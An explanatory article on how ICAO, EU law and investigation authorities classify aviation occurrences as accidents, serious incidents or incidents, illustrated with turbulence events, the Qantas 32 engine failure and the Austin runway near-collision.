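# How aviation classifies accidents, serious incidents and incidents

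## Who records, grades and investigates aviation events

Several organisations, working under different rules, classify civil aviation safety events as accidents, serious incidents or incidents. In an invented example of an event they would have to classify, two airliners, an Airbus registered in Ireland and a Boeing registered in Turkey, are crossing Austria. Controllers there must keep them at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A controller clears the Airbus to climb and overlooks the Boeing above it. The alarm on the controller's screen sounds too late to help. Both crews then follow collision warnings in their cockpits, and the aircraft pass half a mile apart horizontally and 300 feet apart vertically. Both land on time, and nobody is hurt.

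In this case, two aircraft came closer than the prescribed minimum, which is called a loss of separation. Neither was damaged, but they could have collided in mid-air, with some three hundred deaths. Who must investigate depends on how officials classify the event, and they have more than one way of classifying it.

### The organisations

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency through which 193 member states agree common rules for civil flying. It normally leaves investigations to states. Its rules for investigations are in *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), now in its thirteenth edition. The convention, known as the Chicago Convention, is the 1944 founding treaty of international air law. The annex contains Standards and Recommended Practices. According to *Silence as Risk* (2026), an article by Stovold, Wilson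 and Bond for a law firm, a Standard binds a state unless the state notifies ICAO that its own practice differs, while a Recommended Practice is advisory.

Each state must have a safety investigation authority, which looks for the causes of accidents and other dangerous events. Britain's is the Air Accidents Investigation Branch. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) requires such an authority to take no instructions from anyone and to be independent of the offices that license pilots, certify aircraft or run air traffic control.

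Investigators should be independent of the regulator because the regulator's decisions may be among the causes of an accident. The European Union counts the regulator's staff among the persons involved in an accident, alongside the crew and the manufacturer. Regulators therefore attend an investigation as advisers. They may visit the scene and examine the wreckage, but they may not take part in reading out cockpit voice recordings or determining causes.

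An aviation regulator, in most countries a civil aviation authority, licenses pilots, certifies airlines and checks that they follow the rules. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, does part of this work for the whole Union, including certifying aircraft types. Eurocontrol, the European Organisation for the Safety of Air Navigation, supports air traffic management across the continent and developed one of the two grading schemes described later. Airlines and air traffic service providers, which employ the controllers, usually learn of an event first because their own staff were involved.

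### Reporting, grading and investigating

European Union law calls everything these bodies collect an "occurrence", which *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) defines as any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft, its occupants or anyone else, or that could do so if nobody corrected it. The term covers both a crash and the pass over Austria.

The legislators made the scope this broad because the rate of fatal accidents had barely changed in a decade, so growing traffic would mean more accidents. They added that incidents often precede accidents and reveal the same hazards. They based this on experience and gave no figures, but it is hard to dispute that an industry that learns only from crashes cannot learn until one happens.

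In the Austrian case, the Irish captain and the Austrian controller each file a report with their employer, and the employers pass the details to a regulator. The reports then go into the European Central Repository, a database open to regulators and safety investigation authorities across the EU. People who file reports have to describe the event but don't have to explain it.

Grading places the occurrence on a scale so that people can see which reports to read first. The European Union requires each stored report to carry a risk classification, which the national regulator or EASA then reviews, corrects if necessary and endorses.

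Users of Eurocontrol's grading scheme investigate an event before scoring it, according to Eurocontrol's *RAT Guidance Material* (2020). When they lack the information for one item, they leave it blank and accept a less reliable result. Eurocontrol also recommends that panels of experienced investigators moderate the scores, which it regards as a starting point for discussion.

Those investigators often work for the air traffic service provider, and their inquiry is internal. The state conducts safety investigations, which ICAO allows to run alongside internal inquiries. The state's investigation authority gathers evidence, looks for causes and contributing factors, recommends changes where it sees a need, and publishes a final report.

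Austria would be responsible for any safety investigation in the invented case because the aircraft passed each other in its airspace. It could delegate the work to another state. Ireland and Turkey, where the aircraft are registered, could each appoint a representative to take part, as could the states where the aircraft were designed and built.

Authorities decide how thoroughly to investigate an event based on the lessons they expect from it. In 2024, Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch published 36 field investigations, 65 investigations by correspondence and 160 that it describes as record-only, according to Stovold and colleagues.

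### Why a safety investigation assigns no blame

ICAO says the only purpose of a safety investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, and adds: "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." Courts and disciplinary bodies must conduct their proceedings separately. If the Austrian investigators write that the controller overlooked the Boeing, they are naming a cause, which under ICAO's definition does not imply fault. They would then ask why the oversight was not caught sooner. Perhaps the controller was handling too many aircraft, or the alarm's setting made it go off late.

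The argument for this rule is that investigators depend on people who could stay silent. ICAO warns that witnesses will be reluctant to cooperate if investigation records can be used in criminal or disciplinary proceedings. The argument is strongest for near-misses, which leave no wreckage and may leave only some recordings and the memories of a few people with reason to keep quiet. A controller who sees a colleague lose a job over an honest report will be less willing to file one.

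Prosecutors can still bring a case under this arrangement. The European Union protects people who report events through a principle it calls just culture, under which front-line staff are not punished for actions in keeping with their training and experience. The principle does not protect gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Final reports are public, so courts can read them. ICAO holds that using their conclusions to assign liability defeats the purpose of the investigation, but it only recommends that states consider ways to prevent this.

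The separation is also weaker in practice than in principle. Stovold and colleagues identify parallel criminal or judicial proceedings as the most common cause of delay in publishing final reports. They cite data from IATA, the airlines' trade association, showing that 57 per cent of 269 accidents between 2018 and 2023 led to a published final report. Reports are also missing because some authorities lack staff and expertise, and some governments withhold findings about accidents in conflict zones.

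In March 2026 ICAO amended Annex 13 to deal with conflicts of interest and to secure investigators' access to evidence. The amendment applies from 23 November 2028 and carries no sanctions.

### Barriers, and how they measure closeness

One mistake rarely destroys an airliner, because barriers usually prevent it. A barrier is anything that can stop an event from becoming an accident. ICAO calls barriers defences, and its examples include crews and their training, procedures, air traffic control, alerts, backup systems on the aircraft and the strength of the airframe. An accident happens when every barrier in its path fails, so when no accident happens, the remaining barriers show how close the event came to being one.

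Over Austria, the controller did not notice the conflict in time and the screen alarm came too late, but the cockpit warning worked. If it had also failed, only the pilots' eyesight or chance could have prevented a collision. If the controller had made the same original slip but noticed the conflict two minutes earlier and turned the Airbus away, the screen alarm, the cockpit warning and the pilots' lookout would all still have been available, and the event would have been far from a collision.

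ICAO recommends that officials judge how close an incident came to an accident by setting aside the barriers that failed and considering the one that worked, together with any still behind it. They consider how strong these remaining barriers were as well as how many there were. For example, a pilot who happens to look out of the window at the right moment is a weaker barrier than a warning that sounds half a minute beforehand.

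Counting barriers can mislead when they share a weakness. The controller's alarm and the cockpit warning both rely on the transponder, the radio device that reports an aircraft's identity and height. A single failed transponder can disable both, so an assessor who counts them as two separate barriers will overestimate the safety margin.

In ICAO's guidance, an accident avoided only through "providence" is a sign that the defences were limited. The European Risk Classification Scheme (ERCS), the European Union's common method for grading occurrences, is set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) and instead counts providence as part of one of the barriers, though one with the lowest weight. Pelchen-Medwed (2023), in *European Risk Classification Scheme*, a set of slides for EASA, likewise notes that the last barrier left in a serious incident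 is sometimes luck. Both methods still rank an event as very close to disaster if only chance prevented it.

### Outcome, closeness and potential harm

Officials can classify the same event by the injury and damage that followed, by how little stood between it and an accident, or by how bad that accident would have been.

Outcome, closeness and potential harm vary independently. In the pass over Austria, nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged, but the two airliners came close to colliding, and a collision could have killed hundreds of people. If they had been business jets with four people aboard each, flying the same paths at the same speeds, the outcome and closeness would have been the same, but the potential harm aboard would have fallen to eight lives. If the controller had caught the airliners' conflict two minutes early, the potential harm would have been just as large, but the closeness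 would have been lower. A passenger who breaks a leg in turbulence makes the flight an accident by outcome, even if the aircraft was never in danger.

In Annex 13, ICAO separates accidents from all other occurrences by outcome. It separates serious incidents from other incidents by how close they came to an accident, and counts an incident as serious if there was a high probability of one. Potential harm plays only a small part, because the definition requires a credible risk of an accident but does not distinguish between a business jet and a full airliner.

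Eurocontrol grades air traffic events with its Risk Analysis Tool (RAT). For an encounter between aircraft, the grade depends on how near they came, how fast they were converging, and how well controllers and pilots kept the situation under control. The number of people aboard does not affect the grade.

The European Commission asks assessors using the ERCS to identify the worst likely accident that an occurrence could have led to, and then to judge how close the occurrence came to it. The classification combines that accident's potential harm with how close it was, and leaves out the actual outcome.

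The two grading schemes define "severity" differently. In Eurocontrol's RAT, it describes how close the actual encounter was and how poorly it was controlled. In the Commission's ERCS, it describes the accident that could have resulted. The encounter between the two business jets would therefore be as severe as the one between the two airliners under the RAT, but less severe under the ERCS.

A state's duty to investigate depends on an event's Annex 13 category, not on either score, although a score can help officials identify the events they must investigate. Pelchen-Medwed proposes that safety investigation authorities screen incoming reports by their ERCS scores so that they don't miss a serious incident among hundreds of minor ones. The classification of the pass over Austria determines whether the Austrian authority must investigate it. European Union law requires the authority to investigate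 a serious incident involving airliners but lets it choose whether to investigate an ordinary incident.

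## What counts as an accident

The pass over Austria was not an accident, because it hurt nobody and damaged nothing. ICAO calls an occurrence an accident only if it happened in the operation of an aircraft, within a fixed period around a flight, and had at least one of three results: someone died or was seriously injured, the aircraft sustained significant structural damage, or the aircraft is missing or completely inaccessible.

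### The period around a flight

For an aircraft that carries people, the period in which an event can count as an accident begins when the first person boards intending to fly and ends when everyone who boarded with that intention has left. A mechanic working in the cabin overnight does not start this period. If a passenger trips in the aisle and breaks a hip while the aircraft is still at the gate, the injury falls within it.

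Nobody boards an unmanned aircraft, so ICAO uses the aircraft's condition to define the period in which an event can count as an accident. The period begins when the aircraft is ready to move for a flight and ends when it has come to rest afterwards and its main propulsion is off. Since 26 November 2026, Annex 13 has applied to remotely piloted aircraft that have an airworthiness certificate under ICAO's rules or an operator authorised under those rules for international flights. A hobbyist's drone normally has neither, but a state may still investigate a drone crash if it expects to learn from it.

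### Deaths and serious injuries

A death or serious injury counts if it resulted from being in the aircraft, from direct contact with any part of it, or from direct exposure to jet blast. The victim does not have to be on board. ICAO includes parts that have come off the aircraft, so if a falling engine panel kills a pedestrian, the event is an accident.

ICAO's definition of an accident excludes injuries from natural causes, injuries that people inflict on themselves or each other, and injuries to stowaways hiding outside the areas normally open to passengers and crew. A fatal stroke unconnected with the flight, a stabbing in the cabin and the death of a stowaway in a wheel bay therefore do not count as accidents.

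An injury is serious if it meets any one of six criteria:

- it requires more than 48 hours in hospital, starting within seven days of the injury;
- it breaks a bone, other than a simple fracture of a finger, a toe or the nose;
- it involves cuts that cause severe bleeding or damage a nerve, muscle or tendon;
- it involves damage to an internal organ;
- it involves second- or third-degree burns, or any burns over more than 5 per cent of the body;
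- it involves verified exposure to infectious substances or harmful radiation.

A doctor can check most of these criteria with an examination or a scan. The hospital criterion is less objective because hospitals differ in how long they keep people for observation. Officials may also have to wait more than a week after the flight before they can apply it.

ICAO's wording is also circular if read strictly. It defines a serious injury as one that a person sustains "in an accident", but a serious injury may be the only thing that makes the event an accident. *Definition of aviation accident, serious incident and incident*, from Singapore's Ministry of Transport, leaves those words out, which avoids the circularity.

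ICAO classifies an injury as fatal if the victim dies within thirty days of the accident. A passenger who dies on the thirty-first day remains in its statistics as seriously injured. The limit affects the number of deaths, and sometimes the number of fatal accidents, but it will rarely decide whether there was an accident, because an injury that kills someone after a month will almost always have met one of the six criteria for a serious injury. ICAO says the rule is for "statistical uniformity only" and put it in a note, which is not part of the binding text. Thirty days is arbitrary, but without a common limit, a country that followed its injured for a year would appear to have deadlier accidents than one that stopped after a week.

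### Two turbulence accidents

On 27 June 2025, an Airbus A350 carrying 185 people met turbulence at about 27,500 feet while descending towards Shanghai. According to the final report of Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau (TSIB), *A350-900, Registration 9V-SMB Turbulence Event* (2026), everyone aboard was briefly weightless before the aircraft's vertical acceleration reached 2.6 times normal gravity. Several cabin crew rose off the floor. One of them, who had been packing away a tray of drinks in the rear galley, finished tidying, sat down for the rest of the flight, and later learned that he had broken his left ankle.

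Five of his colleagues had minor injuries. No passenger was hurt, the autopilot stayed engaged throughout, and the aircraft was undamaged. The TSIB still classified the event as an accident because he had broken his ankle. ICAO's definition required this, since it counts any fracture as a serious injury except simple fractures of the fingers, toes or nose. If he had instead torn a ligament and spent one night in hospital, the event would not have been an accident, because a hospital stay makes an injury serious only if it lasts more than 48 hours.

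The injury test also determined the classification of a far worse flight. On 21 May 2024, Singapore Airlines flight 321, a Boeing 777 from London with 229 people on board, ran into severe turbulence over Myanmar. According to TSIB's *B777-300ER, 9V-SWM Turbulence Event over Myanmar* (2026), the vertical acceleration went from 1.35 times gravity to minus 1.5 in 0.6 seconds. This can lift anyone not wearing a seat belt out of their seat. The acceleration swung back within the next four seconds, and people in the air would have fallen. One passenger died and 56 people had serious injuries, mostly to the head, neck and spine. The damage that TSIB lists was all inside the cabin and included broken ceiling panels, punctured overhead bins and cracked sidewalls. None of it would have made the flight an accident without the injuries.

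The exclusion for natural causes might have applied to this death. The Thai police, who performed the first autopsy, certified heart failure and fluid in the lungs. The passenger was 73 and had received stents for a narrowed coronary artery five years earlier, but the TSIB counted his death as a fatal injury. Yasmine (2026) reports in *British man on turbulence-hit SIA Flight SQ321 died of cardiac arrest* that an English coroner also considered natural causes in September 2026. A pathologist told the inquest that coronary disease and the physical effects of the turbulence had both contributed, and that the turbulence had brought on the cardiac arrest. The coroner said natural causes might seem right "at first blush", but recorded that the man died as a result of the turbulence.

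The flight counted as an accident regardless of the coroner's decision, because 56 other people were seriously injured. If the passenger had been the only casualty, the classification would have depended on a medical judgement about his heart, and the coroner gave that judgement 28 months after the flight.

### Damage to the aircraft

Damage makes an occurrence an accident only if it both adversely affects the aircraft's structural strength, performance or flight characteristics and would normally require major repair or replacement of the affected component.

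ICAO then excludes several kinds of damage that are common and seldom dangerous. Engine failure or damage does not count if it is limited to one engine, including its cowlings (the outer covers) and accessories. Damage also does not count if it is limited to propellers, wing tips, antennas, probes, vanes, tyres, brakes, wheels, fairings, panels, landing gear doors or windscreens, or to small dents or puncture holes in the aircraft's skin. ICAO also excludes minor damage to rotor blades or landing gear, and minor damage from hail or birds, including holes in the radome (the nose cone that covers the weather radar).

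Much still depends on what "major repair" means, and ICAO offers guidance in an attachment to the annex. An aircraft that has landed safely may still meet the damage test if it cannot safely make another flight without repair. If it can fly again after minor repairs or patching, the event is not an accident, even if the permanent repair later takes far more work. This gives officials a practical question that an airline's engineers can usually answer within days. ICAO also works through particular cases:

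| What happened | ICAO's guidance |
|---|---|
| An engine separates from the aircraft | Accident, even if the damage is confined to the engine |
| Structural damage lets the cabin lose pressure, or prevents it from being pressurised | Accident |
| Broken turbine blades leave through the engine's tailpipe | Not an accident |
| The engine loses a cowling, with no further damage to the aircraft | Not an accident |
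| A wheels-up landing only scrapes the skin, and the aircraft can fly again after minor repairs | Not an accident |
| Mechanics remove a landing gear leg as a precaution and find no significant damage | Not an accident |
| Passengers evacuate in an emergency, without serious injury or significant damage | Not an accident |

The attachment's guidance that a separated engine counts as an accident is hard to reconcile with the definition, which excludes damage limited to a single engine. An aircraft that has lost an engine has arguably suffered more than engine damage, since it has also lost some of its performance. But the definition is binding and the attachment is only a guide to it, so a state could reasonably decide that the loss of an engine is not in itself an accident.

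ICAO also warns against judging damage by repair cost alone. The cost may give some idea of the damage, but insurers may write off an old aircraft because it isn't worth repairing, even though the damage is too slight to count as an accident.

ICAO treats a missing aircraft as a separate ground for classifying an event as an accident, because investigators cannot examine the occupants or the aircraft. It considers an aircraft missing once the official search has ended without locating the wreckage. If searchers have found the wreckage but nobody can reach it, the aircraft is inaccessible, and the event is also an accident.

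### The Qantas 32 engine failure

On 4 November 2010 an engine burst on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board, as it climbed through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), traced the failure to an oil pipe inside the engine. The manufacturer had machined the pipe out of line, leaving part of its wall too thin. A crack grew there until oil escaped and caught fire, and the fire separated a turbine disc from its shaft. The disc then sped up until it broke into three main pieces, which punctured the engine case.

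One large fragment entered the front of the left wing, passed through the front spar (a main structural beam) into a fuel tank, and came out through the upper skin. It started a flash fire in the tank and cut wiring in the wing. Another fragment cut wires under the fuselage that backed up some of the same systems. The crew spent a long time working through the failures before landing, and nobody on board was hurt.

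The ATSB classed the event as an accident, with substantial damage and no injuries. The engine failure alone would not have been enough, but the hole through the spar and fuel tank of a wing clearly met both conditions of the damage test. If every fragment of the burst disc had missed the rest of the aircraft, the damage would have been limited to one engine, and the event would have been an accident only if falling debris had seriously injured someone on the ground. That was possible, since two people on the Indonesian island below reportedly had minor injuries.

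In either case, the faulty pipe would have been just as dangerous to other aircraft with the same type of engine. ICAO now lists engine failures like this one, in which parts break through the casing, as examples of serious incidents when they are not accidents. This change took effect on 18 November 2010, two weeks after the Qantas flight, in the same amendment that introduced ICAO's guidance on damage.

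### Arguments for and against judging by result

The main argument for ICAO's approach is that results are usually easy to establish. An X-ray shows whether an ankle is broken, and a repair record shows what happened to a wing. Airlines, manufacturers and governments may all prefer a milder label than "accident", and a definition based on results leaves them little room to dispute the classification. If officials instead had to estimate how likely a collision had been, two competent people could disagree about the same radar track.

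Results can also be counted and compared between countries that use the same definition, as they mostly do. *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004), from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, follows ICAO almost word for word, although it counts cuts that cause haemorrhage where ICAO requires severe haemorrhage. France's investigation authority, the BEA, treated turbulence as Singapore did in *Accident to the Airbus A320-214 registered F-HBNJ* (2026), which concerns an Air France flight descending to Corsica. Three cabin crew and two passengers were seriously injured, and only the cabin and the radome were damaged.

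Countries that share a definition may still apply it differently. *Serious incident involving the aircraft SE-RST during turbulence* (2025), a notice from Sweden's accident investigation authority, SHK, concerns a flight approaching Brussels on 10 June 2025. The notice labels the event a serious incident but also states that the turbulence seriously injured a cabin crew member. If the injury was serious in ICAO's sense, the event was an accident. SHK may have used "serious" more loosely when describing the injury, or kept a label from the first days of the investigation, which Belgium leads.

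One objection to classifying events by their results is that results depend on luck. If two full airliners miss each other by a few metres, there is no accident, though hundreds of people survived only by chance. A collision between two taxiing aircraft that damages only their wing tips is not an accident under the definition either, and ICAO lists "collisions not classified as accidents" among its examples of serious incidents. Luck can also make an event count as an accident. The A350's turbulence lasted seconds, and if the man in the galley had been sitting down with his belt fastened, the event would probably not have counted as one.

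ICAO notes that the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result", and it relies on the serious incident category so that narrow escapes are investigated too. Accident counts leave those escapes out, so anyone who judges safety by accident counts alone is partly measuring luck. Across the world's airlines the luck partly evens out over a year, but an airline or a small country with one accident in five years can learn very little from its own count.

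The other objection is that the category includes both a broken ankle and a destroyed aircraft. Serious injuries and deaths have largely different causes. In 2024, turbulence accidents caused around three quarters of serious injuries, while loss of control in flight and bird strikes accounted for more than 80 per cent of deaths, according to the ICAO figures in AirlineRatings' *Aviation Safety Needs Renewed Focus*. An airline could therefore improve its accident rate noticeably by keeping its cabin crew seated more often, without making a fatal crash any less likely.

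The accident rate and the number of deaths can even move in opposite directions. Popov (2026), in *Количество авиакатастроф в 2025 году сократилось на 13%*, reported for a Russian broadcaster that ICAO counted 85 accidents in 2025 and that the accident rate fell by 13 per cent, to 2.2 per million departures. Deaths rose in the same year from 296 to 387. Both figures are correct, but they suggest opposite conclusions about whether flying became safer. This objection seems to me stronger than the one about luck, because no neighbouring category makes up for it. Distinguishing an injured ankle from a crash requires the number of deaths, or a grading such as the ERCS, which scores the accident that might have happened.

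### Aircraft with nobody on board

Airline pilots have a complaint about the time period rather than the results. In IFALPA's *Definition of Accident & Serious Incident* (2023), the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations calls ICAO's definitions "too restrictive" because they leave out aircraft that nobody has boarded for a flight. It gives five examples, none of which caused any reported injuries:

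- In July 2013 a fire broke out above the cabin ceiling of an empty, unpowered Boeing 787 parked at Heathrow.
- In April 2014 an unattended Airbus A320 at Yangon rolled into the tail of a parked A319, and both aircraft suffered substantial damage.
- In June 2014 a Boeing 737 at Rome's Ciampino airport rolled backwards into a building.
- Later that month, at Sialkot in Pakistan, a high-power engine test tore bricks out of the pavement, and they struck the tail of another 737.
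- In July 2020 a Boeing 777 freighter caught fire at Shanghai during preparations for departure. The fire burned through the top of the rear fuselage, and the tail collapsed.

IFALPA wants ICAO to recognise any occurrence that causes substantial damage or serious injury, whether or not anyone is on board to fly. Its argument is strongest for the 787 fire. The space above a cabin ceiling typically has no fire detection or suppression, and a fire there in flight would have been much harder to fight. Under ICAO's definition, the classification of such a fire depends on whether a pilot has boarded, even though that has no bearing on the cause.

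After Qantas 32 landed, fuel was leaking from its left wing and the outer engine on that side would not shut down. The passengers had all left after about two hours, but the engine ran for about an hour longer. If the crew had left with the passengers, a fire during that last hour would have come too late to count as an accident. For an unmanned aircraft, the period in which a fire could count would have lasted until the engine stopped.

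Without the limit, however, Annex 13 would also cover workplace safety events, such as a mechanic's fall from a wing in a hangar or a tug driven into a parked aircraft, and investigation authorities would have to spend time on them. ICAO leaves states free to investigate events outside the definition where they expect to learn something, but IFALPA objects that ICAO did not require an investigation in any of the five cases. Extending the definition to fires and failures that could also have happened in flight would address most of this complaint without including every hangar injury, although officials would then have to judge what could have happened, which the present definition does not require.

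### How ICAO checks the classifications

States classify their own accidents and report them to ICAO, which has kept a worldwide database since the 1970s. Initial reports are often incomplete or provisional. In a working paper for investigators in Asia and the Pacific, ICAO (2023) describes how its Occurrence Validation Study Group reviews these reports.

ICAO set up the Occurrence Validation Study Group in 2001, under another name, after a meeting of accident investigators asked for experts to develop safety indicators. The members soon agreed that no single set of indicators would suit every purpose and that a shared list of accidents and serious incidents would be more useful. The group includes investigators, safety analysts and data specialists from states and international organisations, with manufacturers and service providers as technical advisers. It concentrates on commercial air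 transport, according to ICAO's *Occurrence Validation Study Group (OVSG)*.

The group starts its review by teleconference in the middle of the year and completes it at a meeting the following February. Members check the reports states have submitted and add accidents and serious incidents that states failed to report. They then have four weeks to verify each addition with the state where it happened. They also revisit accidents of unknown type and assign the type if investigators have determined it.

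ICAO uses the resulting list to prepare its annual safety report, choose the types of accident that its global safety plan treats as most urgent, and decide which states' safety oversight to audit first. Industry bodies keep separate lists. IATA, the airlines' association, counts accidents by its own criteria in *Appendices for Safety Report 2025*, and its classification task force may add any event it considers relevant, such as certain training flights. IATA and ICAO totals for the same year are therefore not interchangeable.

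The validation group can catch a crash that a state never reported, because news coverage or a manufacturer's records will usually reveal it. A misclassified injury, such as a broken ankle, is much easier to miss. ICAO's paper does not say how often the group changes a state's classification or what happens when the state objects.

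## What separates a serious incident from an incident

ICAO defines an incident as an occurrence, other than an accident, that is related to the operation of an aircraft and "affects or could affect the safety of operation". It classes an incident as serious if the circumstances show that an accident was highly probable, or in its own words that there was a "high probability" of one.

An event can count as an ordinary incident if it could affect safety, whether it is a misheard radio call or an engine fire. A serious incident must also fall within the same period around a flight as an accident, but an ordinary incident can happen at any time. The fire in the empty 787 at Heathrow, one of IFALPA's examples, was outside that period, so it could be an incident at most.

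ICAO created the serious incident category in 1994 and published a list of examples with it. Investigation authorities had only that list and the phrase "high probability" to guide them until ICAO added a test in November 2020.

### What "high probability" can mean

ICAO gives no figure for a "high probability" of an accident. In practice "high" has to mean much higher than on a normal flight, where the chance is about two in a million. It can't mean "more likely than not", because then more than half of all events in such circumstances would end as accidents, and accidents would outnumber serious incidents. For collisions the opposite is true, since airliners come close to colliding far more often than they collide.

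The probability of an accident depends on which moment in the event officials assess it from. A minute before two aircraft would meet, controllers and crews have several ways to keep them apart. Five seconds before, they have almost none, and once the aircraft have passed each other, the probability is zero. ICAO doesn't specify which moment to use. Officials also know that no accident happened, which can make one seem less likely than it was.

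Nobody can calculate the probability of an accident from a radar track and a few statements, so ICAO's test relies instead on a judgement about the defences that remained against one.

### ICAO's two questions

Attachment C to Annex 13 gives a test for distinguishing serious incidents from other incidents. Officials first ask whether there is a credible scenario in which the incident could have become an accident. If there is, they assess the defences that remained against that accident. The defences were "effective" if several remained and all of them would have had to fail together for the accident to happen. They were "limited" if few or none remained, or if only luck prevented the accident.

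| Most credible scenario | Remaining defences effective | Remaining defences limited |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Incident | Serious incident |
| No accident | Incident | Incident |

The scenario has to be realistic, because otherwise officials could imagine a catastrophe behind every event, as *Classifying Serious Incidents Based on Attachment C of Annex 13* (2022), by Australia's investigation authority, the ATSB, explains. When a twin-engined jet loses one engine in cruise, the realistic outcome is a diversion to another airport, so the event is an incident. When a single-engined aircraft loses its engine, the realistic outcome is a forced landing. The defences against damage and injury are effective over an airfield but limited over a town or mountains. When two aircraft lose separation on diverging courses, a collision is not a credible outcome.

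The potential accident can be anything that meets ICAO's definition of an accident, not only a crash. The ATSB points out that this includes a broken bone or structural damage. Godley's *Classifying serious incidents workshop* includes a real case in which a pilot dazzled by the sun landed a light aircraft so hard that its nose gear failed. The ATSB classed this as a serious incident, partly because the landing could have damaged the structure. The category therefore includes events in which nobody was likely to die. ICAO suggests a stricter approach for unmanned aircraft, in which officials consider whether somebody could have been killed or seriously injured, because the loss of the aircraft alone is less likely to justify an investigation.

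When officials classify an event, they ignore the defences that failed, because a failed defence cannot stop what happens next. If four defences fail and the fifth and last prevents a collision, the aircraft came as close to disaster as if the fifth had been the only one. The four failures still matter a great deal to an investigator looking for causes. Officials do not count luck as a defence either. If two aircraft on crossing paths pass within 100 feet of each other and the controller notices only at that moment, the ATSB regards the defences as "definitely limited".

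The test is harder to apply when one strong defence worked and there was little to back it up. In the pass over Austria, only the cockpit warnings worked. Under the ATSB's guidance, defences were "probably effective" if both aircraft had such warnings and both crews obeyed them, which would make the event an ordinary incident. But the only backup was the pilots' eyesight, so it is hard to argue that several defences would all have had to fail. "Serious incident" seems the better classification, though Austrian officials could defend either one.

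Like ICAO's guidance on damage, Attachment C is not binding, and ICAO says only that officials "can" perform the analysis. Hong Kong's investigation authority, the AAIA, says it will do so, and has adopted ICAO's wording and table almost unchanged.

### Why the list of examples is only guidance

ICAO's list has about twenty entries. They include:

- near collisions in which a crew had to manoeuvre to avoid a collision or an unsafe situation, or should have done so;
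- flights that only just avoided hitting the ground under control;
- take-offs and landings on a taxiway, or on a closed or occupied runway;
- fires and smoke in the cabin, cockpit or cargo hold, and engine fires, even if the crew put them out;
- fuel shortages that lead the pilot to declare an emergency;
- the incapacitation of a pilot, if the pilot is alone or if it greatly increases the other pilot's workload;
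- the failure of more than one system in a set of backups that the aircraft must have for guidance and navigation.

ICAO says the events on its list "may be" serious incidents, that the list is not exhaustive, and that a listed event may be an ordinary incident if effective defences remained. For example, two aircraft might begin to converge while five miles apart and turn away in good time, but the turn would still be an avoidance manoeuvre. A new kind of dangerous event, meanwhile, may not match any entry.

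According to the ATSB, some states had been using the list as a checklist, which was one reason for adding the test. The ATSB recommends using the list to decide which events operators must report. The authority can then judge how close each event came to an accident.

Godley's exercises show how the ATSB makes that judgement:

| Event | ATSB's classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft took off at the same time from crossing runways, and one pilot delayed lifting off to pass behind the other | Serious incident | High risk of collision |
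| A light aircraft in cloud sank below the lowest safe altitude, and a controller told the pilot to climb | Incident | The alert came before the aircraft was near high ground |
| A taxiing freighter's wing scraped the wing of a parked business jet | Incident | A glancing contact that left scuffs and paint marks |
| A water heater smoked in a business jet's galley, and an engineer on board cut the power | Incident | The smoke stopped quickly and did not affect the pilots |
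| A pilot's seat slid back 20 centimetres at 300 feet, pulling the nose up, and the pilot leaned forward and regained control | Incident | The aircraft was not about to stall |
| An engine on a Boeing 787 failed and caught fire during the climb, and the crew put the fire out and returned | Serious incident | Confirmed engine fire |

The wing scrape and the galley smoke both match entries on ICAO's list, but the ATSB classed both as ordinary incidents because of the circumstances. It seems to have treated the 787 differently. It gave the fire as its only reason and did not discuss the remaining defences, although the extinguisher had worked and the other engine was still running. The ATSB warns others against using the list as a checklist, but it appears to have used the list that way here. The classification may well be right, since an engine fire can spread to the wing.

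### The near collision at Austin

On 4 February 2023, before dawn, a FedEx Boeing 767 with three people aboard was approaching a runway in Austin, Texas, in freezing fog. A Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 with 128 people aboard was about to take off from the same runway. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American investigation authority, reconstructed what followed in *Runway Incursion and Overflight* (2024).

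The controller could not see the runway through the fog, and the tower had no equipment for tracking aircraft on the ground. When the Southwest crew reported they were short of the runway and ready, the controller assumed they were at its edge and would leave quickly, as Southwest crews usually did. They were still 550 feet from the line where aircraft wait. The controller cleared them for take-off and confirmed to the FedEx crew that they could land. Under American rules, the FedEx aircraft had to be at least two miles away when the Southwest aircraft started its take-off.

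| Time | Southwest 737 | FedEx 767 |
|---|---|---|
| 06:38:47 | Crew reports ready for take-off | 4.4 miles from the runway |
| 06:39:44 | Has just entered the runway | 2 miles from the runway |
| 06:39:55 | Stops on the runway to run up its engines, a precaution against ice | 1.5 miles behind |
| 06:40:14 | Starts its take-off | 3,400 feet behind, at a height of 270 feet |
| 06:40:29 | 1,020 feet along the runway, at 67 knots | Crew abandons the landing, 870 feet behind, at a height of 70 feet |
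| 06:40:31 | 1,350 feet along the runway, at 78 knots | 480 feet behind, at its lowest height of 31 feet |

The FedEx first officer saw a light and then the outline of the 737 through the fog. The captain saw only fog but climbed away on the first officer's call. For a moment the 767 was lower than the top of the 737's tail. As it climbed over the 737, the two aircraft came within 150 to 170 feet of each other, less than the length of the 767. The position data are accurate to about 65 feet. Both flights ended safely, with no injuries or damage.

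The event was a serious incident rather than an accident, because ICAO's test requires only that an accident was credible, and a collision clearly was. At the speeds the two aircraft were moving when the FedEx crew abandoned the landing, the 767 would have closed the gap to the 737 in about seven seconds. A collision was not certain, because the 737 was accelerating and a landing 767 would have braked. The NTSB's *Runway Incursion and Overflight* web summary gives the controller's mistaken assumption as the probable cause of the loss of separation.

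When classifying the event, officials would ignore the several defences that had failed or were missing. The controller had not kept the aircraft apart. The Southwest crew knew that another aircraft was approaching but did not mention that they would stop on the runway. The collision warning systems on both aircraft do not give climb or descend instructions below 1,000 feet. The 737's system probably displayed the approaching 767, but without an audible alert.

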